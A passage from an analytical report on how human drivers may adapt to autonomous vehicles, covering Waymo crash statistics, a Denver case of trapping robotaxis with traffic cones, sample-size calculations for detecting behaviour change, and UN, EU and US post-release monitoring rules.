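and the maker rounds down. The original test contained only 10,000 pushes and 10 collisions. On that evidence $h$ could be 1.8 per thousand, and $f_{\max}$ would be 1.1%, which leaves almost no room for drivers to change.

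The claim's end date comes from the volunteer test. A commuter who meets the AV twice each working day reaches 100 encounters in ten weeks, and the maker has no evidence about what drivers do after that. The maker can extend the claim if it runs a longer test or if the fleet's recordings show that drivers have stopped changing their behavior. The volunteers pushed in during 1.2% of their last encounters, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6%. The true interval is wider because encounters with the same person resemble each other, and people in a simulator risk nothing.

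A claim about a language-model agent needs the same parts, with conversations or attempts in place of encounters. The online shop's reporting table already contains most of these parts.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence that adaptation hasn't undone a real system's safety comes from Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts every such crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

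An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research body, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. That result is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

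Waymo's page doesn't break the figure down by year. The company says most of its research pools all driverless miles and software versions because smaller subsets have less statistical power. But an earlier edition of the page stops at December 2025, so subtracting its totals from the new edition's gives the totals for the first half of 2026. The table covers the four cities that appear in both editions. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and mileages.

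| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 |
| Injury crashes expected from human drivers | 666 | 302 |
| Reduction | 82% | 82% |

The advantage over human drivers didn't shrink at all. With so few crashes, the comparison is still rough: Waymo's risk relative to human drivers could have fallen by 29% or risen by 35%. That rules out a doubling, and it rules out anything like the twentyfold rise in the junction example. (The subtraction assumes that Waymo didn't revise its older crash counts or the human benchmark between editions.)

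Crash types are more informative about other people's behaviour. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes through June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. The reduction for this type is 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the IIHS study, reports that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them.

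If drivers were learning to cut in dangerously or to follow too closely, front-to-rear crashes would probably be the first to increase, but they haven't. In the first half of 2026, Waymo had 31 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, including those in Atlanta, compared with about 67 expected for human drivers. That is 54% fewer, compared with 44% fewer up to the end of 2025. The reduction in secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, shrank from 69% to 40% between the same periods. But only 12 secondary crashes happened in those six months, and with nine categories to check, one should be expected to look bad.

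### What a pooled figure can't show

A cumulative rate changes slowly. If Waymo's injury rate doubled tomorrow and stayed at that level for the next 30 million miles, the headline reduction would fall from 82% to between 80 and 81%, and few readers would notice.

The rate also reflects changes in both the software and other people's behavior. If the cars got better while drivers began to take advantage of them, the two effects could cancel out, as they could in the comparison of the two halves of the table. The record is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole, which is what passengers care about most, but weak evidence that other people haven't adapted. It is also little help in predicting what would happen if the company stopped updating the software.

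To match police records, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a hesitant Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison omits the crash, even though impatience with AVs might well cause such crashes.

The pooled figure also doesn't apply to every city. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The data don't include Denver, where the service started in September 2026.

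Some of the benefit has nothing to do with driving, because an empty car has no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board, and that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures somebody. This is a lesser worry, though, because Waymo's crashes in which any airbag deployed are also down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

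### Traffic cones in Denver

Some people deliberately exploit an AV's caution. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) retells the Denver Post's account of a man who blocks a Waymo with his Toyota Corolla and traffic cones and throws eggs at it. The Waymo stays put because its software treats the cones as the edge of a no-go zone. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 incidents since September. According to *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026), the Corolla is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service.

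Waymo estimates its costs at about 2,000 dollars. The district attorney's office found no damage, so it doubts that the man committed a crime and isn't pressing charges. The trick is therefore cheap to carry out, works repeatedly and has so far gone unpunished. The man started in the month the service opened, so he probably didn't learn the trick from long experience with Waymos in Denver. Protesters had already used cones this way, and a company entering a new city can't assume that people there know nothing about its cars.

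*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes an older case that is closer to a real crash. Its events include a single simulated collision in which the AV hit the vehicle ahead. The other driver had cut in and immediately braked, which the paper calls "consistent with antagonistic motive". But motives are hard to establish from a recording, and one event is not enough to estimate a rate.

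Vandalism is relevant here only if the attackers rely on the car staying put. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless during an attack on a Waymo. The attackers exploited the AV's policy if they knew it wouldn't drive away when a human driver would have, but not if they would have attacked any taxi.

Ordinary faults, which happen without anyone trying to trick the car, need a separate count. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports one on Highway 101 near San Francisco, where a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the cones of a construction zone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, in which Waymos allegedly entered flooded streets, failed to yield to pedestrians or got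 in the way of emergency crews. Better scripted tests could catch many of these faults before release, but they couldn't predict how many people will use traffic cones to trick the cars.

Improving the car in one category can also make it worse in the other. A car that drives past cones more readily is harder to trap but more likely to enter a construction site.

### Why crashes are too slow a signal

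Injury crashes are so rare that a moderate change takes years to detect. Let $\lambda_1$ be the old rate per million miles and $\lambda_2$ the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)^2}$$

million miles before the change and as many after it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a 20% rise from one injury crash per million miles, $m$ is $7.84 \times 2.2 / 0.04$, or about 430 million miles in each period. At Waymo's lower rate of 0.67, it is about 640 million. The fleet adds about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, so each period would last around three years. A doubling is much easier to see and would need about 35 million miles, or nine weeks.

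Behaviour changes show up far sooner because every encounter provides a measurement. To detect a shift of $d$ standard deviations in an average, such as the average gap that drivers leave when they cut in, a company needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

events in each group. The difference between cut-ins in front of Waymos and in front of human drivers was 0.224 standard deviations, which gives an $n$ of about 310. Alhuraish and colleagues found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo in roughly 65 hours of recordings, so a single car might collect 310 in a few days. Since many cut-ins come from the same commuters, a careful company would collect several times as many, and a large fleet could still do it within a day.

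Tracking how other people drive around the AV also helps to explain a crash trend. If injuries rise while everyone drives around it as before, the software is the likely cause. If people push in twice as often but injuries stay flat, the company has an early warning that it would have missed by looking only at crash statistics.

### From behaviour to a safety figure

A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, as the cut-in study showed, so the company has to combine what it observes on the road with what it has measured in simulation:

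$$\hat R = \sum_j f_j\,h_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of encounters in which people do action $j$, taken from the fleet's recordings. $h_j$ is the chance that the action leads to harm, taken from scripted tests in which every simulated driver does it. These tests must use the software version now on the road.

Suppose that in the junction example, drivers push in from far away in 0.8% of encounters, with one collision per 2,000 pushes. They push in from close by in 0.2% of encounters, with three collisions per 1,000 pushes. The total is 4 + 6 = 10 collisions per million encounters. If the close pushes rise to 0.8%, the total becomes 4 + 24 = 28, which is over the limit. Drivers would still push in at only 1.6% of encounters overall, below the repaired claim's 1.8%, so that claim also has a condition about distance.

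A company could watch the following and decide beforehand what it will do:

| What the fleet records | What a change might mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How often drivers push in, and from what distance | Drivers count on the AV to give way | Recalculate $\hat R$. Above 15 per million, run new tests with learning counterparts. Above 20, withdraw the claim. |
| How far away the AV is when pedestrians step out | Pedestrians trust its brakes more | The same, with separate limits for pedestrians |
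| Hard braking and near misses | People leave less margin, or the software has a fault | Review recordings and compare software versions |
| The same vehicle or place in repeated blockages | Someone has found a trick | Check whether others copy it, and train an exploiter to look for variants |
| Crashes nearby that don't touch the AV | Other people pay for its hesitation | Investigate each one |

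The limits should depend on harm rather than on statistical significance. In a fleet with 200,000 encounters a day, a rise in pushing in from 1% to 1.07% of encounters would be statistically significant with one day of data from before the rise and one from after, although it adds less than one collision per million encounters. To allow for holidays, weather and roadworks, the company can use the same sensors to record how people treat nearby human-driven cars.

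Companies should also report the data by software version and by calendar month. A single weekly average mixes drivers who have adapted to the old version with drivers who are surprised by the new one. To study how individual drivers learn, companies should recruit volunteers rather than keep files on other drivers.

### What the law requires after release

The most ambitious rules are the regulations that the United Nations vehicle forum approved in June 2026. They require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system for the life of the vehicle, record safety-relevant data, and continuously monitor and report real-world performance, according to UN News. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But the treaty notice for the binding approval rules, draft UN Regulation 185, is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The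 regulation was therefore not yet in force in early December. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

A companion UN Global Technical Regulation similarly combines a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) with monitoring and reporting after release, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the two drafts rely more on such evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The wording of the safety claim therefore matters more than it would under a fixed test.

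These summaries describe duties to monitor the automated vehicle's performance but mention no duty to check whether other road users have changed their behaviour. A manufacturer could reasonably include that check in its monitoring, and an auditor could ask for it, but a manufacturer that counts only its own cars' crashes and faults may believe it has done enough. The rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists in-service monitoring among the subjects that a UN working group wants to amend or improve, and in October the European Commission proposed a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

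EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, also requires a safety management system and reports of safety-relevant occurrences in service. These reports don't measure ordinary behaviour. Drivers who push in without incident don't normally produce an occurrence to report, however many of them do it.

In the United States, a federal Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. They don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps it private. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. IIHS says the reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Waymo (2025) also notes that companies no longer have to report some minor incidents that happen after 16 June 2025. A drop in reported minor crashes after that date may therefore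 result from the rule change.

The federal reports contain little about what the other driver was trying to do. Companies write the descriptions themselves, and Jang found that at least 46% of the descriptions of crashes with a named police agency didn't mention the police. Researchers can hardly rely on descriptions that omit such basic facts to tell whether another driver cut in because the car was a Waymo.

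Near-miss reports would come closer, because they include people who cut in and avoided a crash. Maxwell reports that a 2026 Arizona bill to require them failed. Under a better rule, each company would report its mileage and a few counts per million miles, such as close cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out, by month and software version. Fleets whose sensors already track every nearby car could produce most of these numbers from existing data.
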